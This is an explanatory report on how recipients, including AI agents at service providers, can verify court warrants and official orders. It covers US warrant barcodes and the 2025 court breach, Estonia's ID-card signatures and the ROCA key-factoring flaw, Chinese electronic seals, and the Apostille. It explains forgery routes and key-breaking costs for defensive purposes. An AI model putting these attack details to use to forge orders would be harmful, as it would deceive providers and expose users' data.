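One experiment replaced an account name or other identifier with a random string in 183 documents. WarrInt caught every change, both in the PDF and in a low-resolution scan of the printed document. A harder experiment, with 145 documents, changed a single character to one that OCR software often confuses with it. WarrInt missed one change from "agent" to "agcnt" in both the PDF and the scan. In another document, it caught an "i" changed to an "l" in the PDF but missed it in the scan.

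Across both experiments, WarrInt missed three of 640 altered identifiers, or about 0.5%. Ukani and colleagues still write in their introduction that WarrInt identifies all attempted forgeries. They mean whole documents, since in both of these the identifier appeared more than once and WarrInt flagged another instance. The claim therefore depends on an analyst taking one red box seriously even when the same name appears elsewhere without one. If an identifier appeared only once, WarrInt would have no other instance to flag.

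A forger would have trouble exploiting this weakness to read a chosen person's email. He would need a current warrant for an account whose name differs from his target's by one easily confused letter, and most warrants stay sealed until after they have expired. Ukani and colleagues think the trick might work better on the email address to which the provider sends the data, because the forger can register whatever lookalike address he needs.

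False alarms depend mostly on whether the warrant has been on paper. PDFs that were never on paper averaged 0.02 false alarms per page. Scanned pages averaged about two, and 90% had six or fewer, but the worst test page had 69. These figures were measured with a filter that ignores text under court seals and stamps. Without the filter, the scanned test pages averaged seven.

Many false alarms are easy to dismiss, such as a box around a speck of dust. To measure the more serious kind, the researchers examined 100 scanned documents with at least one false alarm. In 20 of them, a false alarm fell on an identifier, which is where a forger would make a change. Eight of these arose because the software had read the @ in an email address as "a". Such false alarms might lead an analyst to reject a genuine warrant or, after seeing many of them, to accept a forged one. Ukani and colleagues have not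 yet tested WarrInt with real analysts or court staff, or on creased and stained paper.

The prototype also can't identify the court, because its barcodes contain the signer's public key without a certificate. A forger could sign an invented warrant with his own key, and the barcode page would verify. A finished version would need a PKI for the federal courts. None exists, although federal prosecutors already have PIV cards. Ukani and colleagues would like a certificate for each judge, with one key per district as a stopgap. The prototype reads pages with a Google service, and courts might hesitate to send sealed warrants to a company that receives so many warrants.

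### What WarrInt leaves out

WarrInt is meant to stop people from forging or altering orders. It can't stop an officer from lying to a judge to get a genuine warrant against an innocent person, or a judge or clerk from abusing the office, because the signature would still be valid. In the routine version of the design, the clerk's software would sign the order even when the key was the judge's, so the signature would be better evidence of what the court filed than of what the judge had read.

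Prosecutors issue grand jury subpoenas without a judge, and most districts keep no court copy, so each prosecutor's office would have to adopt the system separately. Police can also ask a provider for data without a court order when they claim that someone is in immediate danger. Criminals forge these emergency requests too, and Ukani and colleagues suggest that such requests may need a different solution. The tests did not cover state courts, although state authorities sent just over 29% of the government legal requests that Twitter received in the year to July 2021.

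Courts could adopt WarrInt gradually, which makes it practical but would also give forgers a way around it. Any federal district can issue a warrant for stored messages held by any US provider, so a forger could use the name of a district that hadn't adopted the barcodes. A forger could also remove the barcode page from a real warrant, and the provider could not tell whether the court had ever added one. Ukani and colleagues propose that a court's certificate give the date from which the court signs everything. A provider could then treat any later unsigned warrant from that court as suspect, much as CISA's statute treats unsigned subpoenas.

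### The 2025 breach and the replacement for CM/ECF

In August 2025 the judiciary disclosed "escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature" on its filing system. The hackers sought sealed documents in espionage and other sensitive cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025), and they used weaknesses similar to those behind a 2020 breach. Bloomberg News reported that Russian government hackers had been inside the system for years.

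The breach weakens Greacen's view that a forger would have to bribe a member of the judge's staff. Another member of the mailing list had objected that outsiders sometimes broke into such systems and planted material. The press accounts describe hackers who wanted to read files and do not mention planted orders. But an intruder who could add an order to the docket would defeat the check the courts recommend. If the courts signed orders with keys kept outside the filing system, a planted order would fail verification. Stolen warrants are also a problem for WarrInt, whose design assumes that attackers can't get signed originals of their choice.

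The courts responded by restricting access to sealed documents. The federal court in eastern Virginia, which hears many national security cases, began accepting them only on paper in July 2025. That September, more than 20 courts announced that lawyers could file sealed documents in CM/ECF but nobody could view them there. These measures protect secrets, but they don't help a provider verify that a warrant is real.

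The judiciary is also replacing CM/ECF. U.S. Courts' *Judges Outline Accelerated Modernization of Case Management System* (2026) gives a timetable two to three years shorter than the original. Six courts were to test the first components during 2026, and district courts were to begin using parts of the system within about a year, ahead of the appellate and bankruptcy courts. Bloomberg Government's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026) reported that Judge Michael Scudder, who chairs the judiciary's technology committee, attributed the faster schedule to the 2025 attacks. The courts expect to pay for part of the work with PACER fees.

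It is unclear whether the new system will sign orders. The March 2026 announcement describes "state-of-the-art security features" and less reliance on local software, but it does not mention digital signatures or certificates for judges. Strong security would protect records inside the system but would not help a company check a PDF that has left it. The new system could still make signing easier, because courts running the same software could all add signatures at filing without 94 separate upgrades. For sealed warrants, courts would also have to ensure that agents passed on the signed file rather than a scan.

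## Estonia's ID card and European qualified signatures

An Estonian official can sign an order digitally with a national ID card, which residents also use to access tax services and vote online. EU law gives that signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one, whereas US federal judges have no standard way to sign orders digitally. In 2017, researchers showed that an outsider could calculate the private keys on hundreds of thousands of these cards and use them to make signatures that would have passed verification.

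### Signature levels and trusted lists

The EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, eIDAS, distinguishes several grades of signature. The University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022), a page for a course on information security, lists four:

| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Any electronic data that a person uses to sign | A typed name or a scribble on a touch screen |
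| Advanced | Identifies the signer, stays under the signer's sole control and reveals later changes to the document | A digital signature from a key pair that the recipient can link to the signer |
| Advanced with a qualified certificate | Also needs a certificate from a CA that a national authority has approved for the purpose | The same, with the private key in a file on a laptop |
| Qualified | Also needs a certified device to protect the private key | The Estonian ID card |

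Only a qualified signature automatically has the legal effect of a handwritten one, and every member state must recognise it, wherever in the EU the certificate was issued. The regulation has parallel grades for electronic seals. Data under a ministry's qualified seal are legally presumed to be intact and to have come from the ministry.

Software can work out for itself whether a signature is qualified, because each member state has to publish a trusted list. This is a signed, machine-readable list of the CAs and other providers that the state has approved, with the history of each approval. The European Commission publishes a signed list of the national lists. Suppose an AI agent at a German cloud company receives an order signed by Mari Tamm, an Estonian official. The agent could take these steps:

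1. Verify the signature and find out which CA issued Tamm's certificate.
2. Use the Commission's list to find and verify Estonia's trusted list.
3. Check that Estonia had approved the CA for qualified certificates when Tamm signed.
4. Read the markings in the certificate that show whether it is qualified and whether the private key is on a certified device.
5. Check that the certificate was valid at the time.

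This makes trust anchors much easier to choose, since one anchor leads to the approved CAs of all 27 member states. But the result describes only the quality of the signature. Estonia issues ID cards to residents in general, so a baker's signature gets the same result as a minister's. Tamm's certificate contains her name and personal identification code but not her employer, which an American PIV card would show. The agent would know who signed but would still have to check whether she holds the office she claims, perhaps against a staff register or a ministry's seal on the same file.

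### What the signed file contains

The card's chip holds one private key for logging in and another for signing, each with its own PIN. Tamm opens the order in DigiDoc4, the official signing software, and enters her signing PIN. The chip then signs the order's hash, as on a PIV card. DigiDoc4 then checks with the CA's server whether the certificate is valid at that moment. In 2022 the CA was the company SK ID Solutions.

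The result is a container, a single file in a European standard format, which holds:

- the original order;
- the signature and the name of the hash function;
- Tamm's certificate;
- the CA's signed and dated answer that the certificate was valid.

A recipient therefore gets nearly all the evidence in one file, but copying the text out of the container leaves that evidence behind. For example, in an online copy, *Estonian eID schemes fulfilment of interoperability requirements according to (EU) 2015/1501* (2025), from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), follows an official letter with the typed words "(Digitally signed)" above a director general's name. An AI agent that received only the letter's text would have no better evidence than a typed "/s/ Jane Smith".

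Estonians can also sign by phone. Mobile-ID keeps the private key on a special SIM card, and Smart-ID splits it between the phone and a server. Both have the same legal status as the card. Arnis Parsovs, a University of Tartu researcher who has studied the card for almost a decade, told the journalist Airika Harrik in 2021 that dozens of people a month were losing money from their bank accounts in phishing attacks on the two phone services. He considered the card far superior in several respects. An agent that accepts every qualified signature would therefore be relying on tools that differ considerably in security.

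### How the ROCA flaw exposed private keys

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described a fault in a software library that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied for its smart-card chips. The fault became known as ROCA, after the paper's title. The researchers found it without seeing the library's code, by analysing the statistics of the keys it produced. The library was in devices that had passed American and international security certification.

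The toy RSA key that signed KEEP used the primes 3 and 11. A 2,048-bit key, like those on the Estonian cards, needs two secret primes of about 1,024 bits each. A chip normally finds them by picking random numbers and testing each until one is prime, which is slow on a small processor. Infineon's library saved time by trying only numbers of this form:

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here M is the product of the smallest primes (the first 126 for a 2,048-bit key), and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. The chip chooses only k and a. No number of this form is divisible by any of the primes in M, so the chip wastes less time on numbers that fail the test.

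The shortcut leaves a fingerprint in the public modulus. With a small M of 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, powers of 65537 leave only 12 different remainders when divided by 210: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. Ordinary large primes can leave any of 48. If the chip picks the primes 227 (210 + 17) and 293 (210 + 83), the public modulus is 227 × 293 = 66,511, which leaves a remainder of 151. The modulus always leaves one of the 12 remainders because the product of two powers of 65537 is another power of 65537.

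Anyone can therefore tell from the public key alone that the library generated it. With M = 210, a quarter of ordinary keys would have the fingerprint by chance. With the real M for 512-bit keys, the chance is about 1 in 2¹⁵⁴. The researchers' test takes microseconds. It recognised all 3 million of the library's keys that they tried and wrongly flagged none of a million other keys.

To break a key, the attacker uses an algorithm by Don Coppersmith that can recover a whole prime from about half of its bits. A correct guess at a gives the prime's remainder on division by M, which is enough for the algorithm to find k. A 2,048-bit key would need up to about 2²⁵⁵ guesses, which is too many to try. But M has 971 bits for keys of this length, and the algorithm needs only a little over 512, so Nemec and colleagues left some of the primes out of M. In the small example, leaving out the 7 turns 210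 into 30 and reduces the possible remainders from 12 to four. For a 2,048-bit key, leaving out primes reduced the search to about 2³⁴ guesses, or 21 billion, at a fifth of a second each.

| Key length (bits) | Most guesses needed | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented Amazon computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2¹⁹ | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 | 2²⁹ | 97.1 days | $76 |
| 2,048 | 2³⁴ | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
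| 3,072 | 2⁹⁹ | 2.84 × 10²⁵ years | $8.13 × 10²⁷ |
| 4,096 | 2⁵⁵ | 1.28 billion years | $366 billion |

The average is half of each figure. The 4,096-bit keys are easier to break than the 3,072-bit ones because the library used a larger M for them, which leaves an attacker more room to shrink M.

Estonia's cards used 2,048-bit keys, the shortest that NIST allows. Breaking one would cost an attacker about $20,000 on average and take at most 140.8 years on one core, or 51 days on 1,000 cores. Nemec and colleagues broke random 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys but did not attempt a random 2,048-bit key. They generated 137,000 keys of that length, picked the 24 that needed the fewest guesses, and broke each within a week. The 140.8-year figure is therefore an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one, because the time grows in proportion to the number of guesses.

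The attack requires only the signer's public key, not the card or the PIN. Every container includes the signer's certificate, which contains that key, so an official who had sent out one signed letter had already disclosed it.

### From the warning to the suspension

Estonia could have learned of the problem earlier than it did. The main events, in order, were these:

- **February 2017.** Infineon discovered the flaw, according to former president Toomas Ilves in IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*. He says that neither Infineon nor Gemalto, which made the cards, told Estonia.
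- **June 2017.** Austria voided a provider's qualified certificates issued before 9 June and wrote to Estonia about it. RIA decided that the letter did not concern the Estonian card, as Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* recounts. A Gemalto representative later claimed to have warned Estonia that month too, but the Estonian agencies called the information very vague.
- **30 August.** The researchers notified Estonia.
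- **5 September.** Estonia told the public, and it closed the online directory from which anyone could look up a resident's certificate.
- **30 October.** The researchers published their method.
- **3 November.** Estonia suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards issued since October 2014. Other counts of the affected cards range from 750,000 to 800,000.
- **31 March 2018.** The period for renewing the affected cards ended.

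For 65 days after the notice, a status check on an affected certificate would still have returned "valid". Valtna-Dvořák (2020), in *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*, explains that revoking the certificates at once would have disrupted health services, tax services, payments and the exchange of documents within government. Leaving a known risk open while preparing a repair was probably the right choice for Estonia, but a relying party could not learn of that risk from a status check. An AI agent that checked only the certificate's status would have accepted an order in October 2017 just as it would have in 2016, while an agent that had also read news of the vulnerability would have had a reason to telephone the ministry.

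The repair was possible because the chip also supported elliptic curve cryptography, whose signature algorithms did not use the faulty code. Estonia could not switch to longer RSA keys because the chip could not generate 3,072-bit ones. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, the Estonian company that worked on the repair, estimates that physically replacing the cards would have taken at least a year. Cardholders could renew from any computer with an internet connection and a card reader. The update replaced part of the card's software, made the chip generate a new key pair and obtained a new certificate. The update system could not serve everyone at once, so Estonia gave priority to about 35,000 people who needed the card for work, from doctors to government officials.

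Suspension also helped, because it blocks a certificate without permanently revoking it. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) contrasts this with the approach of other countries, which revoked their certificates. Under Estonian law, a signature made while the certificate is suspended is invalid. Signatures made before the suspension kept their effect if the signer could show when they were made, which depends on timestamps.

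Estonia's prime minister said in November 2017 that the government knew of no identity theft through the flaw. A government notice of 16 October, described in SC Magazine's *Estonia suspends national 760,000 ID cards found prone to encryption vulnerability*, had also reported no evidence of attacks. These statements offer limited reassurance because an attack would be hard to detect. The attacker calculates the key on their own computer, without touching the card or any Estonian system, and the forged signature looks the same as a real one. A forger would need the CA to confirm that the certificate was valid, and the CA would log that request, but the entry would look like that for any other signature.

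The cost of an attack is better evidence against widespread misuse. Breaking one key on each of 760,000 cards would have cost about $15 billion, at an average of about $20,000 per key, and the method was public for only four days before the suspension. Someone who had found the flaw independently might still have paid $20,000 to break the key of a single official whose signature could release money or data.

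### Private keys made outside the chip

An older generation of cards than the ones with the ROCA flaw had a different fault, which came from where the manufacturer, Gemalto, generated the keys. Estonia's contract required every private key to be generated on the chip and never leave it. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, analysed certificates from the public directory and found that Gemalto had sometimes generated the private keys elsewhere and copied them onto the cards. In several cases it had put the same private key on the cards of different people, who could then have signed as each other.

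The first clue was a pair of cards with the same public key. Two chips that choose their own random primes will practically never produce the same key, so Parsovs suspected that a machine outside the cards had generated it. He told RIA in February 2017, months before the ROCA notice. RIA did not accept his claim without verification and later asked Cybernetica to check it. Cybernetica and University of Tartu researchers compared the public keys statistically and found 74,581 cards whose keys had almost certainly not come from the chip, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. About 12,500 of these cards were still in use when the authorities went public, nearly 18 months after Parsovs's report. Cardholders had two weeks to replace them.

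Arne Ansper of Cybernetica thought Gemalto had probably wanted to save time, because a chip can take minutes or longer to generate a key. Gemalto denied the violation. Estonia sued for €152 million, and the company settled for €2.2 million in 2021. The police said they had no reason to believe anyone had misused the keys, but Ansper doubted that an investigation could ever establish that none had been stolen. Unlike the keys affected by ROCA, these were strong, so an attacker would have had to steal a copy. The attacker could then have signed as the cardholder without the card or the PIN.

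Parsovs also found certificates whose RSA modulus had been corrupted during manufacture. A corrupted modulus is unlikely to be the product of two large primes and may have small factors that a computer can find quickly. In one case he recovered the private key matching the corrupted modulus. Anyone who did the same could make signatures that verify against the certificate, while the cardholder's own signatures, made with the original key, would fail.

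Security audits missed the copied keys for the five years Gemalto made them. Margus Arm of RIA told Harrik that audits can't reveal faults in requirements because they check whether a process meets those requirements. That doesn't explain this case, because the requirement was sound and Gemalto broke it. Parsovs would prefer a design that stays secure even if the manufacturer is malicious. He suggests threshold cryptography, which divides a key among several parties, though he thinks it needs much more research.

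### What a verifier could have noticed

An order signed with a ROCA key between October 2014 and November 2017 would have passed all five of the German agent's checks. The trusted list would not have revealed the flaw, because it records which providers a state has approved, not whether the chips they rely on generate secure keys. Cards with ROCA keys and cards with copied keys would both have had certificates marked as using a certified device. The agent could have learned of the flaw only from outside the signature system.

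Once the researchers had released their test, an agent could have run it on every RSA key it received, with almost no computation. A software update could add similar tests for other known faults. Duplicate keys are harder to catch, since a recipient with one certificate cannot tell that somebody else's card has the same key. Parsovs could because he had a large collection of certificates. Nemec and colleagues likewise sampled about 10% of Estonian cardholders, and say a large study was possible only in Estonia, because its directory was public. Estonia closed the directory in September 2017, which hindered both attackers and the kind of researchers who had found the flaws.

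The normal warning channels worked badly even for the government that issued the cards. RIA concluded that the official notification systems suit incidents that have already caused harm and are poor at passing on vulnerabilities. The same flaw affected cards in Slovakia, Austria and Spain, among other countries, so a company that accepted qualified signatures from across the EU would have had to follow security news from all of them. Ilves complained that other countries were keeping silent about the flaw, but Estonia had also kept the details of an earlier one from the public, after finding it in 2012 in the chips of all cards issued in 2011. Arm told Harrik that nobody could have exploited the 2012 flaw without the physical card.

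Petr Švenda, who took part in the ROCA research, doubts that much has improved. In *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (2025), he lists known faults in secure chips and notes that academics and independent laboratories seem to have found most of them, even though manufacturers and official test laboratories can see the designs. An outsider who wants samples of the chip he examined for the newer Estonian card must sign a confidentiality agreement that prevents publication. The move to elliptic curves did not end the risk, since his list includes a 2024 finding that an Infineon library for elliptic-curve signatures leaked information through electromagnetic signals, although an attacker must be close to the device to measure them.

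Švenda expects people to ask chatbots whether a given chip has known weaknesses, and he warns that the answers will sometimes miss real weaknesses and sometimes report ones that don't exist. He proposes that researchers and manufacturers publish signed test results, each cryptographically linked to the product it concerns. An AI agent could check these results before accepting a signature, but it would need to decide whose results to trust, because a false report of a broken chip could make it reject genuine orders.

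### Estonia's signatures and the European wallets

Estonia still relies on the card. According to RIA's November 2025 document, Estonia first notified its ID card, residence permit card and diplomatic card schemes to the EU in 2018, so the cards can be used to log in to public services in other member states. Cards have used 384-bit elliptic curve keys since the repair. When Parsovs completed his doctoral thesis, *Estonian electronic identity card and its security challenges* (2021), he knew of no fundamental change in production that would prevent keys from being copied again.

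A 2024 amendment to eIDAS requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app where people keep their official identity and other signed credentials, which could include proof of a public office. It must also let them make qualified signatures, free by default. Member states may limit the free signatures to private use, so an official who signs orders at work might need a separate arrangement.

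A provider can keep the signing key in secure hardware instead of on the phone, and use it when the wallet's owner approves a signature. This would avoid some of the trouble with card factories, because a provider can replace a faulty key without touching anyone's card. But a thief can still trick the owner into approving a signature, and the phishing attacks on Estonia's phone services suggest that this is easier than breaking the key.

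Wallets will also give qualified signatures to many more people, most of whom hold no public office. This would make it easier to fool an AI agent that treated a qualified signature as a sign of official authority, because a forger could send it an invented order with a genuine signature in the forger's own name.

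## Electronic official seals in China

Chinese official documents normally carry the issuing institution's seal, so a recipient can see which body supposedly issued an order. An Estonian official's signature, by contrast, shows a name and a personal code but no office. The disadvantage of the seal is that anyone who obtains it can produce documents in the institution's name.

### Why the seal carries the authority

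Rules from the State Council (1999), China's central government, tie the design of official seals to rank. The State Council's own seal is 6 cm across. It issues ministries and provincial governments 5 cm seals with the national emblem in the middle, much as a higher authority issues a CA its certificate.

Companies also have seals, and the law firm Rödl & Partner writes in *China Introduces Nationwide Rules for Electronic Seals* (2025), "Whoever controls the seal, controls the company." *China's New Era of Electronic Seals* (2025), by the law firm ADVANT Beiten, explains that Chinese law presumes a sealed document reflects the company's intention, even if the person who sealed it had no authority. Someone who relied on the seal in good faith may therefore be able to hold the company to the document. Both firms are writing about companies, so whether a government body must stand by an order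 that a clerk sealed without permission is a separate question.

Two criminal cases from Taiwan, which has a similar seal tradition, involved the misuse of physical seals bearing an office-holder's name and title. According to the Taiwan Hsinchu District Court (臺灣新竹地方法院), a school cashier had a seal made for the new personnel director, as was customary, but the director had already ordered one elsewhere. The cashier kept hers and stamped pension lists and travel claims with it, as if the director had reviewed them. The court gave her a suspended sentence of one year and four months. The Taiwan Shilin District Court (臺灣士林地方法院) sentenced a lieutenant at a military hospital to six months. To save time, he had taken his superior's seal from the desk of the colleague who kept it, stamped a vetting list and sent it to the security office. Because the seal was genuine, examining the imprint would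 not have exposed him.

### The 2025 Measures

Chinese cities used electronic seals before national rules existed. Shenzhen began experimenting with them in 2019 and by 2021 was offering every business a free set of four. On 27 September 2025, the State Council General Office issued national rules, the *Measures for the Administration of Electronic Seals* (*电子印章管理办法*, 2025), which took effect immediately.

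Article 2 defines an electronic seal as data that represent a seal and serve to sign electronic documents. The data include:

- the image of the seal;
- its name;
- information about its owner;
- the owner's certificate;
- the "signature creation data", which means the private key.

The cryptographic key behind an electronic seal, rather than its visible image, proves that the seal is authentic. Under Article 5, a compliant electronic seal has the same legal effect as a physical one, and an electronically sealed file has the same effect as a sealed paper document unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

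Provinces and ministries must each designate an issuing department, which handles applications and cancellations, and a producing body, which makes and registers the seals (Article 11). If a city's data bureau wanted a seal, the process would run like this:

1. The bureau applies to the issuing department for approval.
2. The producing body checks the approval and the document that founded the bureau.
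3. It makes the seal with a certificate from a licensed CA. The seal can't outlast the certificate, and its image must follow the rules for physical seals.
4. It registers the seal and provides a service where people can look up the seal's status (Article 17).
5. The bureau reports any suspension or restoration of the seal.

If the city renames, merges or abolishes the bureau, the bureau must promptly apply to cancel the seal, though the Measures set no number of days. If the bureau doesn't apply, the issuing department can start the cancellation (Article 19). Until the producing body records the cancellation, a former employee who still has the key can seal orders that pass a status check, as can happen when a revocation is late.

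Anyone verifying a sealed document must check that the seal was valid at the time of sealing, not just when the document arrives (Article 23). An order that the bureau sealed before it was abolished therefore remains genuine. The rule works only if the verifier can trust the recorded time of sealing, and the Measures do not specify the source of that time.

Under Article 21, whoever owns a seal controls it, and whoever applies it is responsible for that use. Institutions must write their own rules for keeping and using seals. Article 22 requires the sealing process to leave a record that investigators can use to trace the act, but the Measures do not give recipients access to that record. Article 22 also requires non-repudiation, which needs separate examination.

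Articles 25 to 27 aim at nationwide recognition. Government bodies' systems must support compliant seals, and sealed documents are supposed to be recognized across regions, departments and levels of government. The Measures also call for standard seal codes and shared status information. In its explanatory note on the draft (*关于《电子印章管理办法（征求意见稿）》的说明*), the State Cryptography Administration, which regulates encryption, listed recognition across regions and departments among the difficult problems. Without shared status information, an AI agent would have to find the right seal-producing body for each province and ministry whose orders it received.

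The Measures bind administrative bodies, companies, public institutions and social organisations. The most important gap for court orders is in Article 36, which lets other state organs, such as courts and prosecutors' offices, choose whether to follow the Measures. An agent therefore can't assume that a Chinese court's electronic seal is registered under these rules, or treat a missing registration as evidence of forgery.

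### SM2 signatures and the seal standards

Chinese seals use the national signature algorithm, SM2, with the national hash function, SM3. *SM Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3* (2021), an independent specification that the Internet Engineering Task Force does not endorse, describes the same pairing for encrypted web connections. SM2 is an elliptic-curve algorithm, like those Estonia adopted after ROCA. It uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point dG, the sum of d copies of a starting point G. Computing dG from d is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find d from dG when the numbers are large.

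A small example uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, keeping only remainders on division by 17, with G = (5, 1). On this curve the multiples of G repeat after 19 steps, so the signer's other sums keep remainders on division by 19. Suppose the bureau's private key is 7, which makes its public key P = 7G = (0, 6). It seals the order KEEP, whose toy hash was 4:

1. The bureau picks a secret one-time number, 10, and computes 10G = (7, 11).
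2. It adds the hash to the first coordinate: 4 + 7 = 11. This is the first half of the signature.
3. It computes (10 − 11 × 7) ÷ (1 + 7), which comes to 13, because 13 × 8 = 104 and 10 − 77 = −67 both leave 9. This is the second half.
4. The recipient adds the halves, 11 + 13 = 24, which leaves 5, and computes 13G + 5P = (7, 11).
5. The recipient adds its own hash of the order, 4, to the first coordinate, 7. The result, 11, matches the first half, so the signature verifies.

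The recipient has recovered the one-time point without learning the private key or the one-time number. If a forger changes KEEP to DELETE, the hash becomes 18, and 18 + 7 leaves a remainder of 6 instead of 11. Real SM2 uses 256-bit numbers and hashes the document together with the signer's identifier and public key. NIST's Digital Signature Standard does not include SM2, so a company whose software supports only that standard's algorithms would have to add SM2 before checking a Chinese seal.

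The 2014 *Secure electronic seal cryptography technical specification* defines one data structure for the stored seal and another for the result of applying it to a document. A verifier has to check both that the seal is genuine and that somebody applied it to the document in question. *GB/T 38540-2020*, a national standard on the same subject, was still in force in March 2026.

Another national standard, GB/T 33190, defines OFD, a fixed-layout document format used much like PDF. Converting a sealed OFD file for a foreign reader can remove the evidence of its authenticity, just as copying the text out of an Estonian container does. The city of Xinyang's rules, *信阳市政务服务电子印章管理暂行办法*, treat a sealed document as only a copy once someone prints it or converts it to another format.

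Connecting different seal systems takes many more standards. A draft industry standard for a platform for mutual recognition of seals, CCUA's *电子印章互通互认服务平台 接入要求* (2024), cites at least 15 national standards on subjects from certificate formats and timestamps to disaster recovery. Shenzhen's platform also has to work with non-standard seals, according to the Shenzhen government's explanation of its certificate standard (*《电子印章 第 2 部分：数字证书》解读*).

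### Licensed certificate authorities

A government seal's certificate must come from a CA licensed for government work. The State Cryptography Administration's *Measures for the Administration of E-Government Electronic Certification Services* (*电子政务电子认证服务管理办法*, 2024) require a CA applying for a licence to have at least 30 specialist staff, suitable funds and premises, and certification systems located in China that meet national cryptographic standards. A licence lasts five years. The CA must check the identity of each certificate applicant, assess its own compliance every year or hire a specialist to do so, and keep its records for at least five years after a certificate is no longer valid.

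The certificate must state the holder's name, its validity dates and the policy it follows, among other things. Like an American PIV certificate, it has no required field for which orders the holder may issue.

If someone loses money in government business by relying on a certificate, the certificate authority (CA) must compensate them unless it can prove that it was not at fault. This rule helps recipients, who could hardly prove what went wrong inside a CA. It does not cover a clerk's misuse of a seal that has a valid certificate.

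The licensing rules require each CA to publish its licence details on its website, and the regulator makes the licences public too. The rules do not provide for a signed, machine-readable list like the EU's, so whoever configures a foreign AI agent would probably have to assemble its Chinese trust anchors by hand.

### Misuse and the roll-out in 2026

Public accounts of forged or misused electronic official seals in mainland China are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that misuse is rare, because certificate authorities must report major security incidents to the provincial cryptography authority within 15 days, but the rules do not require anyone to tell the public. The 2025 Measures hold people who forge or steal seals liable under existing law and add no new penalties. They also let the body that produces the seals mark improperly made ones as invalid.

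The roll-out has continued unevenly. In August 2026 a guide by the Fujian Economic Information Centre (*福建省政务电子印章业务办理指南*) explained how provincial bodies could apply for a seal with an official letter and a form. USITO's *SCA Released Administrative Measures for the Use of Cryptography in Electronic Certification* announced new national rules on how CAs use cryptography, which took effect on 1 July. An article on revising signature rules in the Taiwanese magazine Netadmin (*電子簽章規範研議修訂 負面表列可成台灣制度參考*) reported that commercial CAs had until 30 June to meet stricter requirements. A commercial CA that outsources identity checks can now lose its licence. The 2024 rules for government CAs are looser on outsourcing, because they let a CA delegate certificate registration to another organisation if it reports the arrangement and accepts liability.

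Some certificate authorities still did not recognise one another's certificates in April 2026, according to *天威诚信携手金蝶深耕AI时代数字信任建设*, a promotional article on Huanqiu for a certification company. The article described this as a problem for businesses, but the company sells a product to fix it, so it had a reason to emphasise the difficulty.

Rules that take effect on 1 March 2027 will promote a blockchain-based identity system for uses that include identifying AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027*. The system could help an office recognise an agent that contacts it, but an agent that receives an order from the office would still have to check the order's seal.

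### Keys that belong to an office and keys that belong to a person

| | Institution's seal | Official's personal signature |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the certificate | The institution | The person |
| When an official leaves | The seal stays valid, and the institution must end the official's access | An employer's certificate needs revocation, but a national ID card still works |
| When the institution closes | The seal needs cancellation | The signature may not show the change |
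| What the recipient can't see | Who used the key | Often, whether the signer holds the office |

An electronic seal is more useful than a personal signature to an agent that must decide whether an order comes from a particular ministry, because the seal identifies the ministry without a staff directory. Institutions also have separate seals, named for purposes such as contracts and invoices, so a contract seal on an order to delete data should make the recipient suspicious.

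An electronically sealed document looks the same to an outsider whether the mayor decided to issue it or a clerk sealed it for their own purposes. In *Official document issuance*, a product demonstration by the Chinese vendor Qiyuesuo, a drafter starts the process, departments and leaders approve the text, and then a "seal administrator" applies the electronic seal. The recipient has to trust that the software won't let the administrator skip the approvals.

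Where the institution stores the key also affects who can misuse it. *三大維度強化憑證機構責任*, a Netadmin article on the duties of CAs, describes two common arrangements. The user can keep the signing key on a USB device, or the CA can hold it and ask for the user's consent each time, for example with a one-time code. A USB device can pass from hand to hand like the stamp of the hospital's personnel director. If a CA holds the key, nobody can carry it away, but the institution depends on the CA's staff and on whoever receives the codes.

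Some Chinese cities also issue seals for individual office-holders. Huainan's *淮南市电子印章管理暂行办法* (2022) distinguishes institutional seals, seals for people connected with an institution, and private personal seals. Xinyang has seals for heads of organisations and finance chiefs, among others. The 2025 Measures also cover personal name seals for official business.

An order could therefore carry both the ministry's seal and the responsible official's own signature, so the recipient would know which office and which person had signed it. Chinese banks already commonly ask for a company's electronic seal and its legal representative's electronic signature on corporate loans, according to Netadmin. However, the second signature adds very little if one assistant holds both keys.

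## Official documents sent abroad through the Apostille and e-CODEX

A German company that receives an order under a Chinese data bureau's electronic seal may not know whether the bureau exists or whether the key belongs to it. A judge's signature from Panama raises the same problem. It is easiest to find out who holds an office in the country that issued the document, so the Apostille and e-CODEX both rely on checks made there. An Apostille is a certificate that a government attaches to an official document, which anyone can then carry abroad. e-CODEX is a network that links justice authorities in the EU, and the sender's system checks the document and sends a report with it. Since August 2026, EU authorities have also been able to order companies in other member states to hand over data, and e-CODEX is part of the channel for those orders.

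### What an Apostille certifies

Before the Apostille, an official document going abroad usually needed legalisation. One official confirmed the signature on it, a more senior one confirmed the first official's signature, and so on up to the consulate of the destination country. The chain resembled a certificate path, except that people had to rebuild it for every document. Loussouarn's *Explanatory Report on the Hague Convention of 5 October 1961* describes how the treaty replaced the chain with a single check in the country of origin.

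The treaty itself is HCCH's *Convention Abolishing the Requirement of Legalisation for Foreign Public Documents* (1961). HCCH, the Hague Conference on Private International Law, is an intergovernmental body. Under Article 5, a properly completed Apostille certifies:

- that the signature is authentic;
- the capacity in which the signer acted;
- where appropriate, the identity of the seal or stamp on the document.

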